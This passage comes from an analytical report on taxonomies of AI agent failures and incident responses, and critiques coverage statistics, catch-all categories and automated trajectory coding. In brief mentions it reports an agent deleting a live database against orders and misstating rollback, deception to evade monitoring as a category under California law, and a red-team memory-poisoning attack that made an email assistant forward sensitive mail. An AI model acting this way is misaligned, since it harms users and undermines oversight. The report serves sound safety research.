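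*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST further from its origins, to agents that automate IT work such as sorting incidents and searching logs. The cloud-service agent in the table does similar work. MAST has no mode for system failures, such as an unreachable endpoint, which made up 14% of that agent's critical failures.

### Responses to incidents

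Coding another source can also expose gaps in taxonomies of how people respond to incidents. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started with a taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risks. MIT researchers had compiled its 23 subcategories from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. To see how well the taxonomy described real responses, Popchanovska and colleagues took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's incident monitor. These entries cover AI in general, not only agents.

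A language model found reported responses in 6,902 entries and drafted categories for them in batches. The researchers compared the drafts with MIT's taxonomy and added nine subcategories, for a total of 32. Seven of the nine belong to four new top-level categories: restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial.

The additions largely reflect the change of source. Frameworks list measures that an organisation can plan, while news stories also report lawsuits, fines and executives who refuse to accept blame. MIT's taxonomy could not have included denial, because it defines a mitigation as something that makes a risk less likely or less harmful.

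The model then classified the responses under all 32 subcategories, with up to five labels per entry.

| Collection | Labels | Share of labels in added subcategories | Entries with at least one such label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 4,218 | 36.9% | 80.5% |
| AIAAIC Repository | 4,500 | 37.1% | 76.9% |
| OECD monitor | 15,276 | 41.9% | 79.5% |

The shares measure how often the model used the added subcategories when it could choose from the full list. Many of these responses had a reasonable place in the original taxonomy, so the shares don't establish that about 40% of responses, or 80% of incidents, did not fit it.

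"Incident investigation", for instance, is the most common of the nine additions, with 23% of their labels. Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as a finer division of existing subcategories for responding to incidents and for testing and auditing. The original taxonomy also listed emergency shutdowns under incident response, but the new one has a separate subcategory for disabling a system or feature. Switching off a faulty chatbot is therefore now coded under an added subcategory, although the old taxonomy would have covered it too.

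The figures for the AI Incident Database show that the share of labels is a poor guide to the new-category rate. If an entry counts as covered when at least one old subcategory fits it, the rate could be almost anywhere from under 1% to 53%. The old subcategories received 2,662 labels, and no entry could have more than five, so at least 533 of the 1,127 classified entries had an old label and at most 53% had none. The rate would be under 1% if the only entries without an old label were the eight that the model marked just "Other".

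Coders could find the actual rate fairly simply by classifying a sample of entries under the original 23 subcategories, with "Other" as an option, before seeing the additions. They would also need the subcategories' definitions. Popchanovska and colleagues gave only the names to both the model and the human annotators who checked it, which makes it harder to tell whether a response fits an old subcategory or merely sounds more like a new one.

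Popchanovska and colleagues set aside 50 articles when building their taxonomy, and found that its 32 subcategories were enough to describe the responses in them. Fifty independent cases that all fit would put an upper limit of about 6% on the share of cases that don't fit. But the researchers chose these articles by keyword search and manual review, and they describe the result as supportive rather than conclusive. Some of the incidents were also not new to the taxonomy. The articles cover the case in which Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him the wrong refund policy, and it also appears in all three collections that the researchers used to build their categories.

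## Fitting agent cases into general AI risk taxonomies

An organisation that already uses a general AI risk taxonomy may prefer to add agent cases to it instead of adopting a new one. Most cases will fit because its categories are broad, but it is harder to tell whether those categories still separate failures that need different responses.

One general taxonomy comes from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which combined the harm categories of earlier taxonomies and used them to code 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Only one harm was new, "overburdening ecosystems", such as when a flood of AI-written stories led some magazines to close their submission pages. The finished taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories.

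They also coded the causes of harm in the same incidents, which required far more revision of the earlier work. They started with a taxonomy of engineering failures, so they added failure modes for how people use a system. Malicious use, the most common mode in the finished list, applies to 198 of the 499 incidents (40%). Existing categories may therefore cover nearly all the harms in a new set of incidents but few of the causes.

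### Extending the taxonomy to agents at work

In 2026 another group of researchers built on this harm taxonomy to develop a taxonomy of risks from AI agents in the workplace. Most of their cases were imaginary risk scenarios. A language model generated 8,356 of them from descriptions of 2,078 job tasks in a US database of occupations. The researchers added 222 workplace AI incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a red-teaming study, in which researchers try to make a system fail. These failures are closer to demonstrated vulnerabilities than to incidents.

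The researchers then extended the taxonomy in three steps:

1. A language model matched each generated scenario to an existing category or subcategory, or marked it as unmatched. The researchers did the same by hand for the incidents and the 11 failures.
2. They looked for recurring themes among the unmatched cases.
3. If a theme belonged within an existing category, they added a subcategory. If it didn't, they added a top-level category.

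After refining the definitions, they had 15 categories and 44 subcategories. By their count, the original taxonomy had 12 categories and 48 subcategories, so they must also have merged or dropped some. (Their 48 probably includes harms that were in the original codebook but that none of the 499 incidents involved.)

The share of cases left unmatched in the first step would be the original taxonomy's new-category rate, but the researchers don't report it in their description of the method.

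The finished taxonomy was guaranteed to cover all 8,356 scenarios because the researchers added categories for those that didn't fit. OWASP's full coverage of the in-scope records in the Agent Incident Registry has a similar weakness.

### A category found only in real incidents

One of the 15 categories, "Geopolitical and Security Risks", contains no generated scenarios. The researchers formed it and its subcategories from the incidents, which made up less than 3% of their cases. Without the incidents, the taxonomy would still have covered every generated scenario but would have lacked this category.

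Generating more scenarios would probably not have helped. None of the 8,356 scenarios was of this kind, which puts an upper limit of about 0.04%, or one in 2,800, on how often the same method produces one. The method starts from a single job task, which steers the model towards things that could go wrong in that task. The researchers use this to explain why another category, risks to the functioning of society, has only 34 scenarios.

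The generated scenarios also differ from reported incidents in emphasis. Only 57 of them (0.7%) involve fabrication by the agent, whereas Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, in 56 of their 499 incidents (11%). The two definitions aren't identical, and neither figure measures how often agents make things up at work. But a team that relied on the generated scenarios could easily give fabrication too little attention.

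The researchers asked 45 workers to rate generated scenarios from their own occupations. Plausibility averaged 4.03 out of 5, but originality averaged only 2.96, and a language model that rated all the scenarios gave them 1.80 for originality. The researchers wonder whether truly novel risks are harder to find with a language model. Generated scenarios are useful for filling out known categories, but they shouldn't count towards the sample size when a team estimates how many future incidents will need a new category.

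### Three taxonomies in the hands of workers

The researchers also tested whether other people could use the taxonomy. They recruited 26 workers from software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance, and gave each of them five cases that had not been used to build the taxonomy. The cases included both generated scenarios and real incidents. Workers sorted each case under the new taxonomy, the generative-AI taxonomy it was developed from, and the domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The taxonomies appeared in random order under neutral names, and workers could answer "no good fit".

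Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) developed the MIT taxonomy in *The AI Risk Repository* from published lists of AI risks, not from incidents. They used best-fit framework synthesis, which starts from an existing framework and adds categories for material that doesn't fit. The version in the test had seven domains and 23 subdomains. The three taxonomies also have partly shared origins. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the repository has since added the generative-AI taxonomy to its sources.

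Workers found a category for 97.7% of the 130 cases under the workplace taxonomy, and for 96.2% and 96.9% under the other two. The best and worst results differ by two cases. Even if all 130 answers were independent, the upper limits on the share of cases with no good fit would be between 6% and 8%, so the test can't show that any of the three taxonomies has better coverage than the others.

These results cast some doubt on whether the workplace taxonomy needed its new categories. Its makers added them because some cases didn't fit the original taxonomy, yet workers using the original failed to place at most five of the 130 cases. The old categories may have been broad enough to cover the new risks. Alternatively, the workers, who were told to choose the best-fitting category, may have settled for one that fit badly.

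In the MIT results, workers put 52% of the cases, about 68, in a single domain called "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Nearly any mistake by an agent is a failure or limitation of an AI system, so the label is rarely wrong but gives little information about what happened. If those 68 cases count as fitting only a catch-all, the share that fit a specific category falls from about 97% to about 45%. This is a strict count, since some of the cases may have belonged in the domain, but it shows how much the 97% figure depends on one category.

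A catch-all category can also make a taxonomy seem easy to use, because people can choose it for many different cases. The researchers therefore left the MIT taxonomy out of their direct comparisons of ease of use. Workers preferred the workplace taxonomy for 54 cases and the generative-AI one for 30, and had no preference for the other 46. A family doctor said that the workplace taxonomy captured the danger to patients from a wrong prescription, while the MIT taxonomy emphasised the technical failure. The doctor was looking for a consequence, so the MIT taxonomy may have fitted poorly partly because it serves a different purpose.

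### Measuring how cases spread across categories

A coverage study could guard against this problem by reporting how its cases are spread across the categories as well as how many fit. The simplest measure is the share of cases in the largest category. A fuller one is the effective number of categories, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

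Each p is the share of cases in one category, and k is the number of categories. The effective number is ten if cases are spread evenly across ten categories, and one if they all fall in a single category.

| Taxonomy | Cases | Number of categories | Share in the largest | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT domains | 130 in the user test | 7 | 52% | At most 3.2 |
| Workplace categories | 8,356 generated scenarios | 15 | 31% | 5.9 |

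The MIT figure of 3.2 is a maximum because the researchers report only the largest domain, and the calculation assumes an even spread across the other six. The two rows also use different cases and coders, so they don't show that the workplace taxonomy is better. A fair comparison would use the workers' choices under both taxonomies.

The workplace taxonomy's largest category, "Erroneous Actions", may also be a catch-all. It covers agents that mishandle data, misread a situation, give bad advice or carry out a task wrongly. An agent that misread a sales figure and one that deleted a live database during a code freeze could both fall under it. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* instead places the Replit database deletion under "excessive agency", which covers agents that exceed their authority.

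The spread also depends on the level of the taxonomy. The largest workplace subcategory, the erosion of people's decision-making and oversight, has 17% of the scenarios. The MIT taxonomy also looks more balanced at this level, at least for AI incidents in general. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used it to label 54,386 incidents from news reports, and the largest subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness", accounted for 20%. The comparison with the user test is rough because these incidents weren't limited to agents and could have several labels. A language model assigned the labels, and it scored only 0.58 out of 1 against expert subdomain labels on a measure that combines missed and incorrect labels.

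A big category isn't necessarily a catch-all, because some failures are simply common. To find out, a team can take the cases in the largest category and see where the same coders put them under another taxonomy. Suppose the 68 cases in the MIT domain were spread across the workplace categories like this:

| Workplace category | Cases from the MIT domain |
|---|---|
| Erroneous Actions | 30 |
| Operational Failures | 14 |
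| Capability Erosion | 12 |
| Defective Outputs | 12 |

The effective number within the domain would be about 3.3, so a reader who saw only the MIT label would miss a good deal of information. If 65 of the 68 were in "Erroneous Actions", the effective number would be close to one, and the reader would miss almost nothing that the workplace taxonomy records. The researchers could calculate this from the answers they already have, since every worker sorted the same five cases under all three taxonomies.

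This check still needs human judgement. Two taxonomies can share a blind spot, and careless coders can spread similar cases over many categories. Someone should therefore read a sample from the largest category and ask whether the cases call for the same safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out that incidents labelled "other" may be signs of an emerging risk, not just labelling errors. Incidents in a broad named category may also be signs of a new risk, but people are less likely to look for one there.

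### Comparing one taxonomy's categories with another's

Researchers can also look for gaps by comparing lists of categories, without coding any cases. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, which divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms. Their table has a row for each of the nine types and marks which ones appear in each of eight other taxonomies. Harm to a person's autonomy, for example, appears in three of the eight. Their own taxonomy necessarily has a mark in every row, because the rows are its categories.

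The workplace researchers took this approach when they compared their 15 categories with ten earlier risk classifications, including MIT's. For each of their categories, they recorded whether each earlier classification had a full match, a partial match or no match.

| Workplace category | Classifications with a full match | Share of generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory Outcomes | 9 of 10 | 4.2% |
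| Physical Risks | 7 of 10 | 5.6% |
| Societal Functioning Risks | 7 of 10 | 0.4% |
| Psychological and Social Risks | 6 of 10 | 4.1% |
| Erroneous Actions | 2 of 10 | 30.6% |
| Manipulative Behaviour | 2 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Operational Failures | None | 8.9% |
| Strategic Failures | None | 3.5% |

Eight of the ten classifications omit operational failures entirely, seven omit strategic failures, and six omit "Defective Outputs", which makes up another 8% of the scenarios. The older classifications cover harm to people well but are much weaker on what an agent does wrong and how it disrupts an organisation. Still, each of the 15 categories has at least a partial match in one of the ten classifications, so none is completely new.

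The choice of classifications affects these results. The ten don't include the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues, although its definition of financial and business harm includes "strategic, operational, legal or financial harm to a business". That would surely be at least a partial match for both of the categories that did worst. The ten also leave out the generative-AI taxonomy, which takes its financial and business category from the same source.

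The researchers also say that manipulative behaviour has a full match only in the two classifications built specifically for agents. But one of the two, MIT's, covers all kinds of AI. A general taxonomy can evidently include a risk that matters for agents, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that only specialised taxonomies do.

The comparison is also limited because it can show what other classifications lack but not what the workplace taxonomy lacks. For instance, none of the workplace taxonomy's 15 categories has privacy in its name, while the generative-AI taxonomy has a category for privacy and security. The workplace taxonomy may well cover privacy in its subcategories. A second table, with the other classifications' categories as rows, would show any such gaps.

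Comparing categories also gives each one equal weight, so manipulative behaviour, with eight scenarios, counts as much as erroneous actions, with 2,558. The comparison of GitHub failures with MAST avoided this problem by counting episodes. Even when a taxonomy has a matching category, a worker might overlook it and choose the catch-all, as may have happened with the MIT taxonomy. Comparing categories is an easy way to find possible gaps, but confirming them requires cases.

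### Whether policy work needs finer categories

Broad categories may still suit policymakers, who don't need to separate one mechanism from another. There is good evidence that such categories are useful to them. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a joint project with MIT that mapped more than 1,000 governance documents onto several broad taxonomies. Risks from several AI systems interacting were among the least covered in these documents, according to an analysis by the MIT AI Risk Repository. A legislator can act on that finding without knowing the many ways such interactions go wrong.

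Some laws also depend on the harm and not on how it happened. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. To apply these deadlines, an official needs to know what damage occurred, but not whether the agent misread an instruction or ignored it.

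But other laws do depend on mechanisms. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, but no harm needs to have happened yet. A regulator who sorted incidents only by the damage done would have no category for deception that had not yet caused harm.

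Catch-all categories can also mislead policymakers about which risks the rules already address. In the same analysis of governance documents, "lack of capability or robustness" was among the most covered subdomains. The AI Incident Database's automatic classifier gave the Replit deletion the same label. Many of the documents under that label might address inaccurate predictions but not agents that exceed their authority, so a policymaker could wrongly conclude that existing rules deal thoroughly with accidents like Replit's.

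The objection is therefore reasonable for setting broad priorities, but not for every use of a general taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* offers the repository as a common frame of reference for evaluators and auditors too, who need to know what to test. The repository has a second taxonomy for causes, but it records only whether a person or an AI caused the risk, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The Replit deletion and a chatbot's wrong answer about opening hours would probably receive the same three codes. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that neither MIT's incident tracker nor the AIAAIC Repository explicitly records the mechanism of an agent failure.

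An incident database can code each case under both a broad taxonomy of harms and a specific taxonomy of agent failures, instead of choosing between them. Sidhu and colleagues see no conflict in this, since different taxonomies help answer different questions. The main obstacle is the work involved. The AI Incident Database already hosts several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

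## Automated coding of agent trajectories

A person may need several minutes to read one agent trajectory, and some trajectories have hundreds of steps. According to Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, a language model can do a first reading for less than four cents, compared with an estimated $3.33 for a person who takes eight minutes and earns $25 an hour. At the lower price, a team could check a taxonomy against thousands of trajectories instead of a few dozen.

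The simplest way to use a model is to give it a finished list of categories and ask which one fits. Barke and colleagues do this by writing their nine categories into the model's instructions. To use a tenth, someone has to write new checklist questions for it and add them to the instructions. A model working from a fixed list can apply a taxonomy quickly, but it won't propose a missing category. In match-or-add coding, which Lu and colleagues use in their system AutoTraceGT, the model compares each new finding with a running codebook and adds a category if nothing fits.

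### How AutoTraceGT decides that a category is new

AutoTraceGT automates grounded theory by giving each stage to a separate language-model agent:

1. The first agent reads one trajectory at a time and labels stretches of behaviour with short codes, such as "abandon partial fix", each backed by a quotation.
2. The second groups the codes from a batch of trajectories into categories.
3. The third, the codebook manager, compares the batch's categories with the running codebook. For each one, it chooses whether to add, merge, split or flag.
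4. Once additions have stayed below a threshold for two rounds in a row, a fourth agent writes an account of how the categories fit together.

The manager decides what is new, but some unusual behaviour never reaches it because the second-stage instructions tell the model to set aside codes that don't fit any category in the batch as "underdeveloped". These codes don't count as additions, so a failure that appears only once in a batch can leave the measured novelty unchanged.

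### What the stopping rule permits

Lu and colleagues describe the stopping rule in two ways. In their algorithm, coding stops when the number of categories added in a round is below the threshold twice in a row. In the appendix, they set the threshold at 0.2, with batches of 30 trajectories, and call it a rate. A rate below 0.2 would let coding stop while almost one decision in five still added a category, but a count below 0.2 has to be zero.

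The results show that they used the rate, because under the count every run would have ended at zero. In 12 runs on software-engineering trajectories, the addition rate in the final round had a median of 0.056 and a maximum of 0.167.

Suppose the manager makes 18 decisions in a round:

| Additions | Addition rate | Passes as a count | Passes as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.056 | No | Yes |
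| 3 | 0.167 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.222 | No | No |

A codebook can therefore pass while it is still growing, and a steady addition rate of 10% would pass in every round. *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric* (De Paoli and Mathis, 2024) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 coded 39 interviews with software engineers and checked each code against the earlier ones. The model produced 534 codes and judged 66 of them to be distinct. After the first interview, about one code in ten was new, and the number of distinct codes was still rising in roughly a straight line at the end. *Big Meaning* (2025) points out that this isn't saturation in the usual sense. On average, however, the rate of new codes would have met a threshold of 0.2.

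The addition rate also differs from the new-category rate because it divides by the manager's decisions instead of by trajectories. Suppose the manager makes 18 decisions for 30 trajectories and two are additions, a rate of 11%. The share of trajectories containing something new would be 7% (2 of 30) if each new category came from a single trajectory, but 33% (10 of 30) if each came from five different trajectories. The denominator seems to include decisions about how categories relate to each other, which could make the rate an even poorer guide to new categories.

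Lu and colleagues chose 0.2 because it was the lowest threshold at which they could finish every dataset at a reasonable cost. With one of their models, a threshold of 0.10 would have required an average of seven more batches, or about 210 more trajectories.

Because the codebook starts out empty, the first round only adds entries. The process can stop after three rounds at the earliest, or 90 trajectories. One codebook for Tau-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, took three rounds, though 1,980 trajectories were available. Codebooks for web browsing and software engineering took four and six rounds. Each of these codebooks therefore came from roughly 90 to 180 trajectories, although the datasets contain thousands.

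Lu and colleagues then had a model mark which categories appeared in each of the remaining trajectories. They don't report how many trajectories contained a failure that no category described. That number would have measured the categories' coverage at the scale that automation makes possible.

### How merging first lowers measured novelty

Under its merge-first policy, the codebook manager adds a category only if it can't find a compatible one. This keeps the codebook short, but borderline cases then count as familiar. A merge can also broaden the existing category, making it easier for the next unusual case to fit.

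The category "edit application errors" shows how this happens. It began with nine supporting codes from software-engineering trajectories. Over ten versions of the codebook, the manager extended its definition twice and merged ten proposed categories into it, which left it with 84 supporting codes. It now covers edits to the wrong file, syntax errors, duplicated code and speculative changes. Each merge is easy to defend because all of these are editing mistakes, but a syntax checker would catch only some of them. It would miss a syntactically valid edit to the wrong file, for example.

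To test the effect of the policy, Lu and colleagues reran the later stages on software-engineering trajectories with instructions that treated adding and merging equally. The codebook ended up with 26 categories instead of 20, although the mean addition rate barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.129, so the rate was a poor guide to the codebook's size. They also turned off early stopping for this run, so the extra categories may partly reflect a longer analysis.

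Merging also affects estimates of how many categories remain unseen. The estimate from Chao's method is that Lu and colleagues had found about 99% of the categories. This is probably too high, because the method depends on rare categories, which merging tends to absorb. The method also assumes random sampling, but Lu and colleagues chose trajectories in light of the existing codebook.

### Comparison with a human taxonomy

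Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's codebooks with *AgentDebug*'s taxonomy, which people had built from failed trajectories. The taxonomy sorts failures by the part of the agent involved: memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level operations. The trajectories come from ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), GAIA (questions that require research and reasoning) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). An expert had also explained in writing why each trajectory failed.

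GPT-5-mini built the codebooks, and GPT-5 judged whether the machine's categories matched the human ones. The comparison has three measures:

- Recall is the share of human failure modes that match a machine category.
- Precision is the share of machine categories that match a human failure mode.
- The explanation match is the share of trajectories in which a machine category covers the expert's written explanation.

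| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human categories | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Machine categories | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Recall | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Explanation match | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

Recall and the explanation match measure how well the machine reproduced the experts' work. On GAIA, it found most of the experts' categories but missed 42% of their individual explanations. A codebook can therefore match a taxonomy fairly well and still describe many failures poorly.

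Precision matters more for testing whether the human taxonomy is complete, because a machine category with no human counterpart might indicate a gap in the taxonomy. But precision doesn't measure the new-category rate, since a category with one example counts as much as a category with 50.

The percentages are also only approximate, because many don't follow from the category counts. For example, 75% of 15 human categories would be 11.25 categories. In a later check, Lu and colleagues list 17 machine categories without a human match: seven for ALFWorld, eight for GAIA and two for WebShop. These counts would give precisions of 65%, 53% and 85%.

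It is also unclear whether all three codebooks met the stopping rule, which requires at least three batches of up to 30 trajectories. Lu and colleagues refer to about 500 annotated trajectories per benchmark, but their list of datasets gives 100 for ALFWorld and 50 each for GAIA and WebShop. If the smaller numbers are right, the GAIA and WebShop codebooks could have met the rule only with batches smaller than the 30-trajectory maximum.

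### Real gaps, finer splits and artefacts

On GAIA, AutoTraceGT produced a category called "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", in which the agent announces a new plan but then carries on as before. The human taxonomy has no such category, and Lu and colleagues argue that it can't easily express one, because the failure lies between the planning and action modules. A coder who had to choose one module would not record the mismatch between them. This looks like a real gap in the taxonomy, at least at the level of specific types.

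A WebShop category is better described as a finer split of the human taxonomy's "inefficient plan". The agent switches rapidly between paging through results and restarting its search, without learning from what it sees. "Inefficient plan" would cover this, though not very informatively. GPT-5 still counted the machine category as unmatched because it was instructed to reject a match between a specific failure and a broad category that also covers unrelated ones. This rule is sensible for finding missing detail, but most coverage studies count a case as covered if a broad category fits, so they would have reported fewer gaps.

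A category could also go unmatched because of the method. The first-stage instructions forbid technical terms such as "hallucination" and "tool call", to stop the model from importing familiar labels. The resulting names can differ a lot from those in a human taxonomy, even when they describe the same failure.

Two graduate students reviewed all 17 unmatched categories alongside excerpts from the trajectories. They judged every one to be a real behaviour, and both classed 14 as related to failure. At least one student classed each of the other three as neutral. This is good evidence that the categories aren't artefacts of the automated coding. But the students weren't asked whether an existing human category could cover each one, so their review can't distinguish real gaps in the human taxonomy from finer splits of its existing categories.

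The students also checked GPT-5's judgements on 100 pairs of categories, half of which it had called matches. Kappa was 0.74 between the two students, and 0.66 and 0.76 between GPT-5 and each student. Most of the disagreements were about pairs that GPT-5 had called different. Where the students agreed with each other, they overturned seven of GPT-5's non-matches and one of its matches. GPT-5 therefore probably overcounted the gaps.

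Even a low error rate could affect which categories count as unmatched. A machine category for ALFWorld counts as unmatched only if GPT-5 rejects all 15 human categories as matches. If one in 20 of its non-matches were really a match, and these errors were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of the 15 rejections was wrong. This is only a rough guide because real errors probably cluster on the harder pairs, but it would be worth having people compare each unmatched category with the full human list.

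### Repeated runs and different models

Lu and colleagues tested whether AutoTraceGT's categories were mostly noise by checking whether repeated runs produced similar codebooks. They used three datasets and four models, and ran each combination three times on separate sets of trajectories. They then converted each codebook into a list of numbers representing its average meaning and measured how similar these lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The median similarity was 0.929 for repeated runs of the same combination and 0.791 for codebooks from different combinations. The second figure is a baseline, because any two lists of agent behaviours will have something in common.

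They also checked whether different models found similar categories in the same data. Codebooks that different models produced from the same dataset overlapped more than codebooks from different datasets, even those produced by the same model. The overlap was also higher than in almost all of 1,000 shuffles of the dataset labels. The categories therefore depend on the trajectories and not just on the model.

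These checks are weaker evidence of completeness. The codebooks with 20 and 26 categories had a similarity of 0.957, higher than that of typical repeated runs, so the measure can hardly detect several missing categories. All four models also come from OpenAI and could miss the same categories. In a smaller test on software-engineering trajectories, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced codebooks with a median of only 11 categories.

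Another system, AdaMAST, builds a separate taxonomy for each agent system. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) compared its taxonomies for six domains by dividing the number of codes two taxonomies share by the number of distinct codes in both. The average overlap was 0.14, the score two lists of 20 codes would get if they shared five. When the researchers reduced the codes to broad kinds of failure, such as looping or breaking format rules, the overlap rose to 0.50. A taxonomy from one domain would probably miss many specific types of failure in another, but fewer of the broad kinds. Differences in wording may explain some of the low overlap, so the overlap between two taxonomies built separately for the same domain would be a useful baseline.

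AdaMAST can also revise its codes as an agent changes. During one long run on mathematics problems, it added some codes and retired more, going from 36 to 16. Retiring codes keeps the list relevant to the current agent, but a failure that came back after its code was retired would look new.

### Match-or-add coding of deep research agents

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of 14 failure types built from about 1,000 of these reports. Five language models from different companies coded the same records, starting from a few seed concepts. A model first tried to match each failure to a concept in the codebook, and added a new one if none matched.

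The algorithm matches concepts by name, so a reworded version of an existing concept counts as new. Afterwards, the researchers measured similarity in meaning to find likely duplicates, had a model merge them where appropriate, and dropped rare concepts. They did this separately for two groups of agents.

| Coding model | Group A: proposed | Group A: after first clean-up | Group B: proposed | Group B: after first clean-up |
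|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 197 | 21 | 477 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 125 | 21 | 214 | 17 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 19 | 12 | 364 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17 | 11 | 109 | 17 |
| Grok 4 | 17 | 8 | 29 | 16 |

For group B, DeepSeek proposed 16 times as many concepts as Grok from the same records, but ended up with fewer after the clean-up. The raw number of additions evidently depends more on how a model words and divides its concepts than on how many kinds of failure there are. AutoTraceGT avoids much of this inflation by merging first, but it risks hiding new kinds of failure. The deep research study has a similar risk at a later stage, because a rare concept may be a new failure.

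After further merging, the researchers had 51 concepts, which people and models then grouped into the 14 types. The researchers tested these types on 36 records from two agents that they had not used to build the taxonomy. They found no new types and concluded that the taxonomy was saturated. If the 36 records were independent, the upper limit on the rate of new types would be 8%, but records from only two agents are unlikely to be independent.

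The failures are well spread across the types. The most common type, in which an agent makes up convincing but unfounded content, accounts for 19% of failures, and the effective number of types is about 8.8 out of 14. So the good fit isn't due to a single catch-all type, although types such as "lack of analytical depth" could apply to almost any weak report.

### Task failure and harm

Most of these trajectories come from benchmarks, where failure means the agent didn't complete a task. An agent that buys the wrong item in WebShop has failed, but no customer has lost money. These runs can show how agents go wrong, but they aren't incidents, and a taxonomy that covers them all could still omit many kinds of harm.

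An agent can also cause harm while succeeding at its task. If a coding agent fixed a bug but exposed a password, a benchmark that checked only the fix would record a success. AutoTraceGT also reads successful trajectories, so it could detect the exposure, but the outcome label would not reflect it. Many of its categories don't describe failures. In the software-engineering data, one category covers agents that reproduce a bug before trying to fix it, which is associated with success. Some of the additions that keep its codebook growing may therefore describe new ways of doing a job well.

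The tasks also limit which harms can appear. If a benchmark doesn't include an attacker, coding more of its trajectories won't produce a category for prompt injection. A simulated shop can't show what happens when a real customer relies on an agent for months.

Some failure categories overlap with real harm more than others. Deep research agents often invent sources, and invented references have ended up in published work, such as Deloitte's report for the Australian government. An agent that repeats the same search in a simulated shop is less likely to hurt anyone, though the same behavior in a live system could run up a large bill.

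Companies could learn more by coding trajectories from agents in everyday use, where the consequences are real. Lu and colleagues caution that logs containing users' content would need separate consent and privacy review. Coders would also need to know what happened after the agent stopped, because a trajectory can record that an agent sent an email but not how it affected the recipient.

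## How taxonomies changed after computer use and tool protocols arrived

The changes between versions of a taxonomy show where its publisher thought the old one fell short. Microsoft and OWASP published taxonomies of agent risks in early 2025, before most companies were using computer-use agents or MCP, and both have since revised them. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has been extending its older catalogue of attacks on AI to cover agents.

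### Microsoft's 2025 version

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a list of 27 failure modes for agents, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues). The taxonomy separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. It also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

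| | Security | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Existing | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 27 |

Microsoft said at the time that the team had catalogued failures from its own tests, refined the list with other groups in the company and interviewed outside developers. Some categories had concrete evidence. To demonstrate memory poisoning, for example, the team planted an instruction in an email assistant's memory, and the assistant forwarded sensitive messages to an outsider in four of ten trials. The rate rose above 80% when the team told it to check its memory before replying. Other categories were closer to predictions, because Bryan and colleagues also considered systems that developers were still planning. They warned that the list was not exhaustive.

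The Replit deletion happened three months later, and the list covers it fairly well. "Excessive agency" covers agents that go beyond what people expect of them, although its definition gives insufficient direction as the cause and Lemkin had given clear orders. "Hallucinations" covers incorrect information that an agent presents as fact, which includes the invented data and the false statement about rollback. That statement was hard to place in Wang and colleagues' taxonomy.

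### The seven additions of 2026

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced seven new failure modes in June 2026. The taxonomy now has 34 if Microsoft kept all the original categories, but the announcement gives no total and doesn't specify whether any were merged or dropped. Microsoft may have changed some, since it reports that a year of red teaming "falsified" some of its predictions, though it doesn't name them.

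| New category | Closest 2025 category | Main reason for the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | Cross-domain prompt injection | New surface |
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Function compromise | New surface |
| MCP and plugin abuse | Function compromise | A new standard had outgrown the old category |
| Goal hijacking | Agent compromise | Old distinction too loose |
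| Inter-agent trust escalation | Agent impersonation | Old distinction too loose |
| Session context contamination | Memory poisoning | Old distinction too loose |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | None | A familiar failure had become more serious |

Microsoft names the older category only for MCP abuse and goal hijacking. The other matches come from comparing definitions, and some of the reasons are also debatable.

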